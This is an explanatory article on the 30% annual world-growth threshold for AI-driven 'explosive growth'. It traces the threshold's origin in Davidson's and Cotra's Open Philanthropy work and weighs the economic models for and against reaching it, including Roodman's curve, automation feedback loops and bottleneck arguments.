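# The 30% Threshold for Explosive Economic Growth from AI

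## What the 30% threshold says and where it came from

In debates about artificial intelligence, explosive growth means growth of the world economy by more than 30% a year. That is about ten times today's rate and about three times the fastest growth any large country has sustained. The definition comes from Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a long report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. Davidson examined whether advanced AI could cause such growth by 2100 and concluded that it was plausible but far from certain. Economists and AI researchers have argued over the 30% threshold ever since, and some think it is set at the wrong level.

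### The definition

Davidson defines explosive growth as annual growth of gross world product (GWP) above 30%, and he estimates the probability that this will happen by 2100. GWP is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. In a companion post, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Davidson explains that GWP also equals the world's population multiplied by average income, so it doubles if either one doubles while the other stays the same.

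The threshold therefore concerns total output, not output per person. For this century the difference is probably small: if population grew by 1% a year, 30% growth in GWP would mean growth of about 28.7% per person. The difference matters more for the distant past, when much of the growth in output came from population growth. Davidson gives two reasons in a footnote for using the total. He had set out to forecast GWP, and the GWP series provides the strongest argument for explosive growth, since output per person fits the accelerating pattern less well. The choice of measure therefore slightly favors the case for explosive growth.

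The threshold also applies to world output, so a boom in one country counts only as far as it raises the world total, though it could do that quite fast. Suppose a country with a tenth of world output doubled its output every year while the rest of the world grew 3% a year. World growth would be about 13% in the first year, 20% in the second and 32% in the third, because the country's share of the total would keep rising. This is why Davidson thinks one country willing to remove the obstacles to growth would be enough to reach the threshold.

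Explosive growth is easy to confuse with two other terms, frontier growth and super-exponential growth. Frontier growth is growth of output per person in the richest and most technologically advanced economies, for which Davidson mostly uses the United States. It has run at about 2% a year since the late 19th century. GWP grows somewhat faster, at about 3%, because it also reflects population growth and catch-up by poorer countries. Growth is super-exponential when its percentage rate rises over time, say from 1% to 2% to 3%, however high or low the rate is. The world economy's growth was speeding up in 1800, for example, but was far from explosive. An economy that grew by exactly 35% every year would be growing explosively but only exponentially, because its rate would stay constant.

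Davidson's headline definition doesn't specify how long the growth has to last, so read literally, a single year above 30% would qualify. In an appendix that extrapolates past growth, he looks for the "first year" of explosive growth but describes it as sustained growth above 30%, without saying how long it must be sustained. He sets a minimum only in Appendix G, where he works out his own probabilities. There, GWP per person must grow by more than 30% a year for more than ten years, beginning before 2100. The length matters because a single year above 30% could be a rebound from a deep slump, while a decade at 30% would multiply output about fourteenfold, more than growth of 3% a year would from 2021 to 2100.

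### What 30% a year amounts to

If output grows at a rate g, then after T years it has multiplied by (1 + g) to the power T. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for T gives the doubling time:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

Output doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth and in about 2.6 years at 30%. Over 25 years, 30% growth multiplies output about 700-fold, compared with roughly twofold at 3%. At 20%, output doubles every 3.8 years and grows about 95-fold over 25 years, so an economy growing at 30% ends up more than seven times the size of one that started equal and grew at 20%.

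World growth is still close to the 3% used in the comparison. In October 2026, the International Monetary Fund forecast 3.1% for the year (ABC News, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026). Hou Xintong (2026), writing in Chinese for the business outlet Yicai, gives 3.5% for 2025 and 3.4% for 2027.

Davidson illustrates the rate by imagining past changes happening ten times as fast. Electrification in Britain and the United States ran from about 1880 to 1950, and at that speed it would have taken about seven years. The first commercial mobile phone went on sale in 1983, cost about $10,000 and offered half an hour of talk time. By 2021 around 3.5 billion people used smartphones, a change that would have taken about four years. He allows that fundamental physics might advance no faster than it does now, so long as other sectors made up the difference. He also does not assume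 that explosive growth would be good, since that would depend on its effects on human welfare and the planet.

### From the Industrial Revolution to a number

The 30% figure came from an attempt to define "transformative AI" more precisely. Open Philanthropy had been using the term for AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, needed a more measurable definition for a draft report forecasting when such AI would arrive. She explained her choice in a 2022 interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. Economic growth was roughly 0.1% a year before the Industrial Revolution and roughly 1% after it, a tenfold acceleration. Growth is now 2 to 3% a year, so another tenfold acceleration would take it to 20 to 30%.

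Cotra counts AI systems as transformative if selling them freely wherever profitable would speed up economic growth tenfold. Davidson's threshold depends on how fast the economy actually grows. The makers of transformative AI in Cotra's sense might keep it for some other purpose, such as military advantage, so it could exist without explosive growth.

Cotra's forecasts prompted Davidson's report. She put the probability of transformative AI at about 50% by 2050 and about 80% by 2100. Davidson thought these were high probabilities for an extraordinary claim and asked whether economics gave strong reasons to dismiss them. He reasoned that if growth economists had good grounds for expecting GWP to grow at about 3% a year until 2100, that would rule out explosive growth, and therefore transformative AI. But ruling out explosive growth rules out transformative AI only if the term means AI that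 actually raises growth, which is how Davidson paraphrased Cotra. Under her own definition, slow growth would be evidence against transformative AI but would not rule it out.

Between the two reports, "20 to 30%" became "more than 30%". Davidson gives no reason for preferring 30% to 20% in his main text, footnotes or Appendix G. He comes closest in the companion post, where he notes that the global economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900 and asks whether it could grow ten times faster. That would be 30%, whereas ten times frontier growth would have been 20%. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus had already used 30% in January 2020. The choice did little harm for Davidson's immediate purpose, because growth above 30% is also above 20%. If economics cannot rule out the higher figure, it cannot rule out the lower one. The choice matters more to anyone who treats 30% as the point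 at which AI's effect on the economy becomes important, because the derivation doesn't show that 30% is such a point.

### The next tenfold step

A historical reason for thinking in multiples of ten is that the growth rate of GWP has risen tenfold twice in estimates going back to 10,000 BCE. Davidson took his long-run figures from his colleague David Roodman, who had fitted a mathematical model of accelerating growth to those estimates.

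| GWP growth rate | First passed | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% a year | about 5000 BCE | about 2,300 years |
| 0.3% a year | about 1400 | about 230 years |
| 3% a year | shortly after 1900 | about 23 years |
| 30% a year | not yet | about 2.6 years |

On this view, 30% is the next row of the table. Davidson uses the sequence mainly to answer people who say that 30% is too far outside experience to take seriously. On the same grounds, someone could have wrongly dismissed growth of 0.3% in 5000 BCE or 3% in 1750. He also points out that the steps have come closer together. The first tenfold rise took more than 6,000 years and the second a few hundred, so a naive extrapolation puts the third within decades.

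The argument shows that a lack of precedent is not enough to rule out 30% growth, but it is much weaker as positive evidence for 30%. The early figures are very uncertain, and Davidson accepts that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600. In that case the first step disappears and the table records only one acceleration, around the Industrial Revolution, which is little evidence of a pattern. Davidson's dates are also inconsistent. In the footnote behind the table, growth passes 0.3% in 1400, but in his reply to the sceptics he treats 0.3% as the highest rate anyone had seen by 1750. The extrapolation has also, in a sense, already failed once. Going by the dates in the table, the second gap was about a thirteenth as long as the first. If the third had shrunk by the same proportion, growth would have reached 30% in the 1940s.

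Growth at the frontier levelled off. Output per person in the United States has risen by about 1.8% a year for 150 years. On a logarithmic chart this is close to a straight line, with the Great Depression as the only real interruption, though if anything growth has slowed since 2000. Extending that line gives frontier growth of about 2% a year until 2100, and GWP growth slightly above that.

The short, fairly reliable recent record and the long, shaky historical one support different forecasts. Davidson trusts the recent record more for the next few years and gives the long one more weight as the horizon lengthens. From the data alone, he would neither rule out explosive growth this century nor expect it. That seems about right, so the case for crossing 30% has to rest on an explanation of why growth stopped accelerating and how AI might make it accelerate again.

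### Davidson's probabilities

Davidson gives two figures for the probability of explosive growth by 2100, and they look inconsistent. He puts it above 10% in the conclusion of the main text and at about 30% in his outline of the appendices.

The first figure is a lower bound. He assigns a probability of more than 30% to sufficiently advanced AI being developed in time, and more than one third to explosive growth given such AI. Multiplying 30% by one third gives 10%, so the combined probability is above 10%.

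The second is his best guess, and Appendix G shows how he built it. He uses a "virtual worker", meaning AI that can do any task a top human worker could do remotely, as his marker and estimates the probability of it arriving by 2080, which leaves two decades for growth to build up. He derives a probability of 50% from Cotra's method and gives it 70% of the weight. He interprets a survey of AI experts as implying 45% and gives that 15% of the weight. The rest goes to his earlier report, which implies 15% based on how long other ambitious technologies took to arrive. The weighted average is 44%, which he rounds to 45%.

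He then puts 80% on such AI having a strong tendency to produce explosive growth and 75% on no unforeseen bottleneck preventing it, which together make 60%. Multiplying 45% by 60% gives 27%. He also allows a 2% chance of explosive growth if such AI isn't developed, which adds about one point and brings the total to about 28% before rounding.

The two figures also refer to different events, but that does not explain the gap. The event in Appendix G is growth in output per person above 30% for more than ten years, which is a stricter condition than one year of growth in total output above 30%. Other things equal, the stricter event should have the lower probability, but it has the higher one.

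The exact threshold makes little difference to his forecast. He gives about 40% to growth per person below 1.5% a year, about 25% to growth between 1.5% and 5%, and only about 8% to a lasting rise above 5% that never becomes explosive. (With his probability of explosive growth, these rounded figures add up to slightly more than 100%.) Lowering the threshold from 30% to 20% would raise his probability of explosive growth by only a few points, because he expects that AI able to push growth well past 5% would probably push it past 30%. For someone who expects bottlenecks to hold growth at 10 or 15%, whether that growth counts as explosive depends on where the threshold is set.

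Davidson does not claim much precision for these estimates. He had done very little research on bottlenecks, and if he had estimated the 60% directly, he would have said something closer to 75%. He writes that on a different day his overall probability might have been as low as 15% or as high as 60%. He does regard it as robust that the probability exceeds 10%, the figure he put in the main text.

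## The case that AI could push growth above 30%

The argument starts with a curve that David Roodman, whose figures are the source for the tenfold steps in growth, fitted to twelve thousand years of world output in a 2020 post for Open Philanthropy. Extended forward, the curve passes 30% growth within decades. It already fails to match actual growth, though, and the economic mechanism behind it is the stronger part of the case.

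### Roodman's curve

Without the random shocks that Roodman adds, the model is one equation:

g = a × Y^B

Here g is the growth rate of GWP, Y is its level, and a and B are constants estimated from the data. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, a bigger economy grows faster, and output reaches infinity at a finite date. Roodman's fitted curve implies a B of about 0.56, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by almost half.

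Solving the equation gives a growth rate of g = 1 / (B × years left before GWP becomes infinite), or roughly 1.8 divided by the years left. Roodman's data run from 10,000 BCE to 2019, starting with an estimated GWP of $1.6 billion (4 million people living on $400 a year each). On the fitted curve, GWP becomes infinite in 2047, give or take 16 years. Without random shocks, growth passes 30% around 2040. With them, the median first year of explosive growth is 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065.

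Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output possible but avoidable. In the fitted model, however, the chance of never reaching it is negligible. Since no economy can produce infinite output, the equation must stop holding at some point. This could happen before or after growth reaches 30%, which is what matters for the threshold. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and jokingly forecast that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, which is a discouraging precedent for Roodman's equation.

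Roodman's curve has gone wrong in a similar way. It implies growth of about 7% a year by now, more than twice the actual rate. To test the model, Roodman fitted it to the data before each date and forecast the next value. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, and every value since 1990 has been lower than forecast. Random errors wouldn't cluster like this. The good fit over the earlier millennia is also less impressive than it looks, because most people lived near subsistence until 1800, so the output figures for that period are largely population estimates.

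Davidson built a variant that starts from the world's current growth rate. Whenever GWP rises by a factor of 1.6, the variant multiplies the growth rate by a ratio drawn at random from the changes seen over similar periods in history. This moves the median first year of explosive growth from 2043 to 2082 and widens the 80% range to 2035–2870. Giving less weight to old data moves the median to about 2090. The long-run record therefore still allows explosive growth this century, but it no longer gives a date worth planning around. Both versions assume that whatever made growth accelerate in the past still does.

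### Why growth accelerated and then stopped

Economists usually explain the acceleration by the fact that many people can use the same idea at once. Every farmer can use the same plough design, even though only one can use a given plough at a time. If the world had twice as many workers and machines, it could duplicate every workplace and produce twice as much without new designs. If its technology also became twice as productive, output would quadruple. Doubling all the inputs, including technology, therefore more than doubles output, which is called increasing returns.

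Increasing returns speed up growth when the inputs are accumulable, meaning that more output leads to more of them. In Roodman's example, an economy starts with one unit of each input and produces one unit of output. In the first generation, it invests enough to double every input, including technology, so output rises to 2 × 2 = 4. With four times as much to invest, it then adds four units to each input instead of one. Each input rises from 2 to 6, and output rises to 6 × 6 = 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

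For most of history, all the main inputs to production could grow as output grew. More output provided more tools and fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Michael Kremer found some evidence for this loop in 1993 by comparing five regions that had been cut off from one another since about 10,000 BCE: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Their levels of technology in 1500 ranked in the same order as their initial populations. The chance of this match occurring at random is 1 in 120, although Eurasia may also have started with better plants and animals to domesticate.

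The loop broke when birth rates fell. From about 1880, people in the richest countries had fewer children as their incomes rose, so extra output made people richer and better educated but no longer led to more people. Economies could still accumulate machines and technology, but not labor, and the returns to machines and technology alone were too weak to keep growth accelerating. This explanation fits the timing well, since growth in the most advanced economies has been roughly steady since about then.

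AI that could do any worker's job would restore the loop in which ideas raise output, output supports more workers, and more workers produce more ideas. Total labor would be human labor plus AI labor, and an economy could invest its output in more AI workers much as it invests in more machines. The loop could also run faster than it did when it relied on population growth, because building a machine takes less time than raising a child.

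The early data are shaky, and they also fit a single jump in the growth rate around the Industrial Revolution that had little to do with population. If that is what happened, AI might still cause another jump, but the past gives much less reason to expect one. Davidson leans towards the population explanation and thinks there is about a 75% chance that population growth was the ultimate source of the past century's steady growth.

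### Why harder ideas need not stop it

Researchers have to work harder and harder for each advance, and an obvious objection is that this will smother any new acceleration. Growth economists build the problem into what they call semi-endogenous growth models, in which research drives technology but each further advance takes more research than the last:

rate of increase of A = A^φ × X

A is the level of technology, X is research effort, and φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is below 1, research effort has to keep rising for technology to grow at a steady rate. In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated φ at about −2 for the US economy, which means that each 1% rise in technology takes about 3% more research effort than the last.

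The feedback loop can overcome the rising difficulty of research if it generates research effort quickly enough. Suppose technology improves by 1%. In today's economy, where capital earns about 40% of income, that eventually raises the capital stock by about 1.7%. Capital also makes up only about 40% of research inputs, so research effort rises by about 0.7%. Improving technology by another 1% takes 3% more research effort, so the loop fades unless the number of human researchers keeps growing.

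Now suppose machines can do all human work in research and production, and only land and natural resources, with a 10% share, cannot be expanded. The same 1% improvement eventually raises capital by 10% and research effort by 9%, which is three times the increase in effort the next advance requires. Growth therefore accelerates even though ideas get harder to find at the rate Bloom measured. Davidson's tipping point in this model is a capital share of 75% in both research and production.

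The margin is comfortable, but it depends on automating both research and production. If production still needed human workers, output would grow only as fast as technology made those workers more productive. Growth would then accelerate only if φ were above zero, and Bloom's estimate for the whole economy is well below that. Davidson's main reply is that working out how to automate a job is itself research, so fully automated research would soon lead to automated production. This seems plausible for software but less obvious for nursing or construction.

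### How fully AI has to replace workers

In these models, AI doesn't have to be a perfect substitute for people. The usual test is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose a standard production formula gives machines and workers equal weight, and the number of workers is fixed at one. If the elasticity is 0.5, output can never exceed 2, however many machines there are, because workers remain essential. If it is 2, output grows without limit, eventually by about a quarter of a unit for each extra machine. The threshold is an elasticity of 1, above which enough machines can make up for any missing worker, though the number needed may be very large.

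AI will replace people in some tasks long before others, so Davidson puts more weight on models that track separate tasks than on those that treat the whole economy as one blend of machines and workers. In the task models, automating a fixed set of tasks raises output only once. Growth stays higher only if new tasks are automated at a steady pace, and it accelerates only if that pace increases. Davidson guesses that explosive growth would require AI that greatly speeds up automation across a very wide range of work in production, research and putting new technology to use.

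### How long 30% would take

Even complete automation does not bring 30% growth at once. The simplest model of a fully automated economy is

Y = AK

where K is the stock of machines, including AI, and A is how much a unit of machinery produces in a year. If the economy invests a share s of its output and a share δ of its machines wears out each year, the stock of machines grows at sA − δ. Output grows at that rate plus the growth rate of A:

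growth of output = gA + sA − δ

Suppose the economy invests a quarter of its output (s = 0.25), loses 5% of its machines a year (δ = 0.05) and starts with A at 0.35, so a machine takes about three years to produce its own value. These numbers only illustrate how the formula behaves.

| Growth of A | Output growth at the start | Level of A needed for 30% | Years to reach 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 4.75% | 1.36 | about 136 |
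| 3% a year | 6.75% | 1.28 | about 44 |
| 10% a year | 13.75% | 1.00 | about 11 |

Growth accelerates in every row, because A keeps rising and machines make more machines. But an economy with total automation and slow technical progress would take 136 years to reach the threshold, or about 67 if it invested half of its output instead of the quarter the table assumes. Explosive growth within a few decades therefore requires machines that both replace workers and quickly become productive enough to pay for themselves in about a year.

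In 2001, Robin Hanson modelled an economy in which computers do all human work and their productivity doubles every two years, which is roughly how fast computers have improved. Growth in the model rose from 4.3% to 45% a year. Whether this result applies to the real economy depends on how much of the future capital stock improves like computers rather than like buildings and power stations.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI reviewed the arguments for and against explosive growth in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They found three main arguments in favor. First, the economy could again have increasing returns once AI labor can be accumulated. Second, the stock of AI workers could expand quickly, depending on how soon a machine pays for itself. Third, automating a large part of the economy in a short time would make output jump, which could raise growth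 for a while even without increasing returns. They also considered nine objections and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They took regulation and physical bottlenecks in production more seriously, and were unsure how fast automation would go and how much superhuman abilities would be worth. They put the odds of explosive growth this century at roughly even, higher than Davidson's 30%.

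Epoch followed this in 2025 with GATE, a model that ties the growth equations to computing power. Investment buys chips and better software, which automate more tasks, and the extra output funds further investment. Users can change the assumptions, including how much computing power full automation would take. GATE is therefore much more useful as a way to see what a given belief about AI implies for growth than as independent evidence that the belief is right.

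### Partial automation and the 2026 model

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), concludes that growth could take off while people still do most of the work. The paper uses "explosive" for growth that keeps accelerating, whether or not it has reached 30%. Its model has several research sectors that feed one another. This creates a technological loop, in which better software and better chips make AI researchers more productive, which speeds up further work on both. There is also an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth accelerates if the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns to ideas.

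A stripped-down version of this condition, much simpler than the paper's full network, gives a rough idea of how much automation that would take:

fS × rS + fH × rH + fA × rA / (1 − α) + fY > 1

Each f is the share of work that AI does: fS in software research, fH in hardware research, fA in all other research and fY in producing goods and services. Each r is the return to research in that field, the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1%, and r equals 1 / (1 − φ). The first two terms make up the technological loop and the other two make up the economic loop. General technology and automated production belong to the economic loop because they raise output, which funds more computers. The formula includes capital's share of income, α, because extra output also funds ordinary machines, which raise output further.

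Hardware dominates the sum. Bloom's team estimated φ at 0.8 for computer chips, far above the figure for the whole economy, which gives a return of 1 / 0.2 = 5. For software the sum simply assumes a return of 1, the point at which fully automated software research would only just sustain itself. For other research, φ of −2.1 gives a return of 0.32, and dividing by 0.6 (for a capital share of 40%) makes it 0.54. If AI does the same share f of the work in every automated field, these rough thresholds follow:

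| What AI partly automates | Condition | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware research only | 5f > 1 | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | (5 + 1)f > 1 | 17% |
| All research and production | (5 + 1 + 0.54 + 1)f > 1 | 13% |

The same sum suggests why a little automation outside software research could matter so much in the paper's own simulation, which Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress. When they assume that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, output approaches infinity within six years, so growth must pass 30% along the way. In the simplified condition, with its assumed return of 1, fully automating software research only brings the total to the borderline. The 5% in other sectors adds about 0.33, mostly through hardware, which puts the total above it.

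The low thresholds from the simplified sum depend heavily on two further assumptions. One is the return of 5, which comes from the decades in which chipmakers kept up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If the return fell to 2 as chips approached physical limits, the threshold for hardware research alone would rise from 20% to 50%, and the threshold for automation everywhere would rise from 13% to about 22%.

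The simplified calculation also sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at exactly 1. If tasks are harder to substitute than that, the ones left to people become bottlenecks, and automating a fixed 13 or 20% of the work would not be enough to keep growth accelerating. Davidson and colleagues find that their result still holds with bottlenecks if further tasks are automated fast enough. The percentages are therefore better read as the point where acceleration could begin, and growth would need continued automation to reach 30%.

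## The case that growth will stay well below 30%

No large economy has sustained growth much above 10% a year. China came closest, averaging about 10% for roughly three decades after 1980, partly by adopting technology that richer countries already had. Many economists who doubt that growth will reach 30% still expect AI to become extremely capable, but they think the rest of the economy will hold growth back.

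### What 30% would involve

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, reviewed Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy and thought 30% growth very unlikely. He distrusted the argument that growth could rise tenfold because it had done so before, since nobody knows how fast ancient economies grew. Growth of 3% a year is ten times an ancient rate of 0.3% but a hundred times a rate of 0.03%, in which case the same reasoning would make 300% growth look possible. In his view, history shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson agreed that the ratio was sensitive to the estimate of ancient growth, but replied that anyone who counted in percentage points in 1600 would have wrongly ruled out 3% growth.

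Jones also calculated that 25 years of 30% growth in income per person would make people about 1,000 times richer (exact compounding gives about 700). American incomes are now about 100 times the starvation level, so by his figures the economy would have to repeat all the productivity gains in history ten times over. Davidson replied that much early progress went into feeding more people, so incomes understate it. He preferred to say that ten years at 30% would bring about as much progress as a century at 3%. Jones conceded that he might have overstated the comparison, and said a decade of 30% growth seemed more plausible than a longer run. Davidson's forecast requires only a little over a decade.

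Jones's more practical worry was that doubling productivity every two and a half years would mean scrapping aircraft, factories and skills soon after people had paid for them, and that owners and workers would resist. Davidson suggested an easier route to rapid growth. Some people already consume more than $1 million a year, against a world average of about $10,000. Bringing everyone up to that level would multiply output by 100, enough for 18 years of 30% growth, and he thought it would need little new infrastructure.

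That last part is hard to believe, since rich people spend heavily on large houses, good locations and other people's time. A more modest version is easier to defend. Davidson puts average world income at about a sixth of the American average, so closing the gap would take just under seven years at 30% annual growth. Jones objected that poor countries have failed to adopt existing technology largely because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and he saw no reason AI would fix those. Davidson answered that a shortage of skills also keeps countries poor, and that AI could supply skills directly.

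Growth specialists have mostly expected the coming decades to resemble the recent past. In a 2018 survey that Davidson cites, Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus asked experts about growth in world output per person from 2010 to 2100. The median forecast was about 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. This is weaker evidence against a decade of 30% growth than it looks, because the forecasts were for a 90-year average. Eighty years at 2% and ten at 30% would average 4.8%, about two and a half standard deviations above the median, so the survey suggests that such a decade is unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

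### Why fast-improving products stop mattering

The main economic objection concerns bottlenecks, the essential tasks that improve slowly. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may be limited by what is "essential and yet hard to improve". They built on William Baumol's "cost disease", the tendency of slow-improving services to become more expensive relative to other things.

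Growth in total output is roughly an average of growth across products, weighted by how much people spend on each. When a product becomes much cheaper, people buy more of it, but usually not enough to maintain its share of spending, so its growth counts for less in the total. If refrigerators cost a tenth as much, for example, a family would probably spend the savings on other things, such as a holiday, rather than buy ten times as many refrigerators.

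Suppose an economy makes two products and at first spends half its income on each. Productivity doubles every year in one and rises by 5% a year in the other. Workers and machines can move between products, but their total number is fixed. The elasticity of substitution between the two products is 0.5.

| Year | Spending on the fast product at the start of the year | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|
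| 1 | 50% | 41% |
| 2 | 42% | 34% |
| 3 | 34% | 28% |
| 6 | 17% | 15% |
| 11 | 4% | 7% |

Economic growth exceeds 30% for two years and then slows towards 5%, even though productivity keeps doubling in the part that made up half the economy at the start.

As American farming became more productive, it shrank from about half of the country's output to a couple of percent. As an example of that productivity, Benjamin Jones cites an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine in 2018. Computing seems to be following the same pattern. The share of US business income that goes to computers and related equipment peaked at about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3%, despite the enormous increase in computing power.

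Another economist who reviewed Davidson's report put the chance of explosive growth near zero even if AI could replace people at every task, but put the chance of productivity growth on that scale at about 20%. The estimates differed partly because people might choose more leisure. If their wages rose by 10% a year, they might retire at 35 or work 15 hours a week, and output would then grow more slowly than productivity. Davidson replied that human hours would stop mattering once machines did the producing. The reviewer accepted the logic but doubted that people would want ever more machines, while allowing that they might never have enough of better health. That exception is important because if AI opened up valuable new things to spend on, such as much longer lives, spending would move towards AI's output instead of away from it.

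### How tightly bottlenecks bind

With an elasticity of 0.5, total output is a weighted harmonic mean of the output of each task:

Y = 1 / (w₁/y₁ + w₂/y₂ + …)

Each y is a task's output relative to today, and the weights w add up to 1. If AI makes the output of 90% of tasks unlimited and the other 10% do not improve, the terms for the unlimited tasks shrink to zero, which leaves 1 / (0.1/1) = 10. Output can rise at most tenfold, and an economy growing at 30% a year would reach that limit in under nine years.

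This assumes that people whose tasks AI takes over don't move into the tasks that remain. If they all did, and were as good at the work as the people already there, the remaining tasks would have ten times as many workers and the limit would be a hundredfold. That would allow between 17 and 18 years at 30%. The limits also change enormously with the elasticity:

| Elasticity | Half of tasks unlimited | 90% unlimited | 90% unlimited and workers move |
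|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 times today's output | 1.8 times | 18 times |
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |

Economists disagree widely on the question in the "half of tasks" column. Timothy Taylor's blog Conversable Economist (2026) reports a calculation by Charles Jones of Stanford in which replacing half of all inputs raises output by 19%, a figure that matches an elasticity of 0.2. Benjamin Jones told Davidson that making half of tasks infinitely productive would raise income by 50%. Davidson used an elasticity of two thirds and found a fourfold increase, equal to about five years of 30% growth.

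Published estimates of the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers centre on about 0.5. The elasticity between tasks is probably lower, because the published figures also reflect firms' ability to shift more tasks to machines. But the estimates come from economies in which costs changed gradually, so they are an unreliable guide to one in which most work costs almost nothing.

Automating a task may not remove the bottleneck either. As Benjamin Jones points out, self-driving cars replace the driver but don't shorten the journey, and more of them could make traffic worse. Faster travel would take an invention, and inventing often requires slow experiments. An AI physicist that needed a larger particle collider to test its theories would still have to wait for someone to build it.

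### A forecast built on weak links

The most detailed attempt to quantify the argument is *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), by Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti. In their model, production consists of tasks that either people or machines can do, and firms automate a task when machines become cheaper. To measure past automation, they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and judge when machines had taken them over. By this count, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

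They then simulated future growth with a model in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. In the January 2026 version, the elasticity was 0.5, people's productivity at a given task rose 0.5% a year, and machines improved five percentage points a year faster. Growth accelerated, but very slowly. Output per person was 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been with steady growth, and 19% higher in 2060.

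Jones and Tonetti warned that these numbers were very preliminary and would change, mainly because they were based on ChatGPT's estimates of automation. The near-term result is also sensitive to AI's effect on research. When they added a one-off 25% rise in research productivity, the gain by 2040 rose from 4% to 22%.

In March, Jones and Tonetti lowered the elasticity to 0.3, and the gain by 2060 fell to 13%. They also added a faster case, in which machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth in that case approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. In his May slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) raised the growth figure for 2040 to 13%. Jones and Tonetti released a further version through the National Bureau of Economic Research in November.

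The slow case has changed little through these revisions, with growth still around 2.5% in 2060. The fast case weakens the paper as evidence that growth will never reach 30%, because without permanent human tasks even this model crosses that threshold before 2060.

Dominic Coey argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) that little in the model is specific to AI. In the model, research improves all tasks at once, whereas real firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks. It also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and no stock of digital workers that investment could expand. Coey doubts that relationships fitted to data from past decades will hold once AI changes how research works. These criticisms are fair, though he concedes that suggesting extensions is far easier than building a model that includes them.

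Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' answer to bottlenecks is to keep automating them. Jones and Tonetti's own equations give a rough idea of how fast that would have to go. If capital's share of income stays steady,

growth of output per person ≈ 0.5% + x / (1 − σ)

where x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year and σ is the elasticity. The 0.5% is people's own improvement. With an elasticity of 0.3, growth of 30% requires x to be about 18%. The historical figure for American private business is about 2%, and even the computer and software industries have managed only 3 to 4%. A decade at 18% would take automation from 81% of tasks to about 97%, so the machines would have to get through much of the work that has resisted them longest.

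Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Charles Jones, predicts general-purpose robots as capable as a typical person around the end of this decade, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. On this view, the remaining weak links would be inputs such as energy, and the elasticity of substitution between human and machine tasks would hardly matter. The disagreement is then mostly about when robots will be able to do ordinary physical work, which cannot be determined from growth data.

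### Early signs

If AI were about to transform growth, some of the change should show up beforehand. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus proposed seven tests for this, including whether productivity growth is accelerating, whether capital's share of income is rising, and whether information technology makes up a growing share of the economy. Most of the tests came out negative, and he concluded that a takeoff was not near.

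More recent figures are mixed. Capital's share of income in American private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, as Nordhaus's reasoning would predict before a takeoff, but the falling share paid to computers points the other way. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, found that AI's effects on overall productivity growth still appeared small. It judged that the causes of a recent pickup in productivity probably predated the spread of generative AI.

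AI companies are growing extremely fast, and Carollo and colleagues found that these companies already account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. But software is only about 2% of the American economy. Even if AI companies made up half of the software industry, doubling their output in a year would add only about one percentage point to American growth, and perhaps a quarter of a point to world growth.

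All this is decent evidence against 30% growth in the next few years, but much weaker evidence against it in 2060 or 2100. In the slow case of Jones and Tonetti's model, an economy heading for infinite income and one that will eventually stagnate look the same for 75 years.

### Why Moll and Imas expect 4 to 5%

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) respond to predictions from the AI industry, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's forecast of 10 to 15% growth a year. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively and accept that a textbook growth model can produce double-digit growth. But they consider growth above 10% in advanced economies extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and call 4 to 5% a much more reasonable baseline. Moll has a bet on a related claim.

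One recommended approach is to ask how much richer people will be in 15 years before working out the growth rate. Growth of only 4.7% a year would make people twice as rich, even though doubling sounds like a lot. Growth of 16.6% would make them ten times as rich, and 30% would make them about 50 times as rich.

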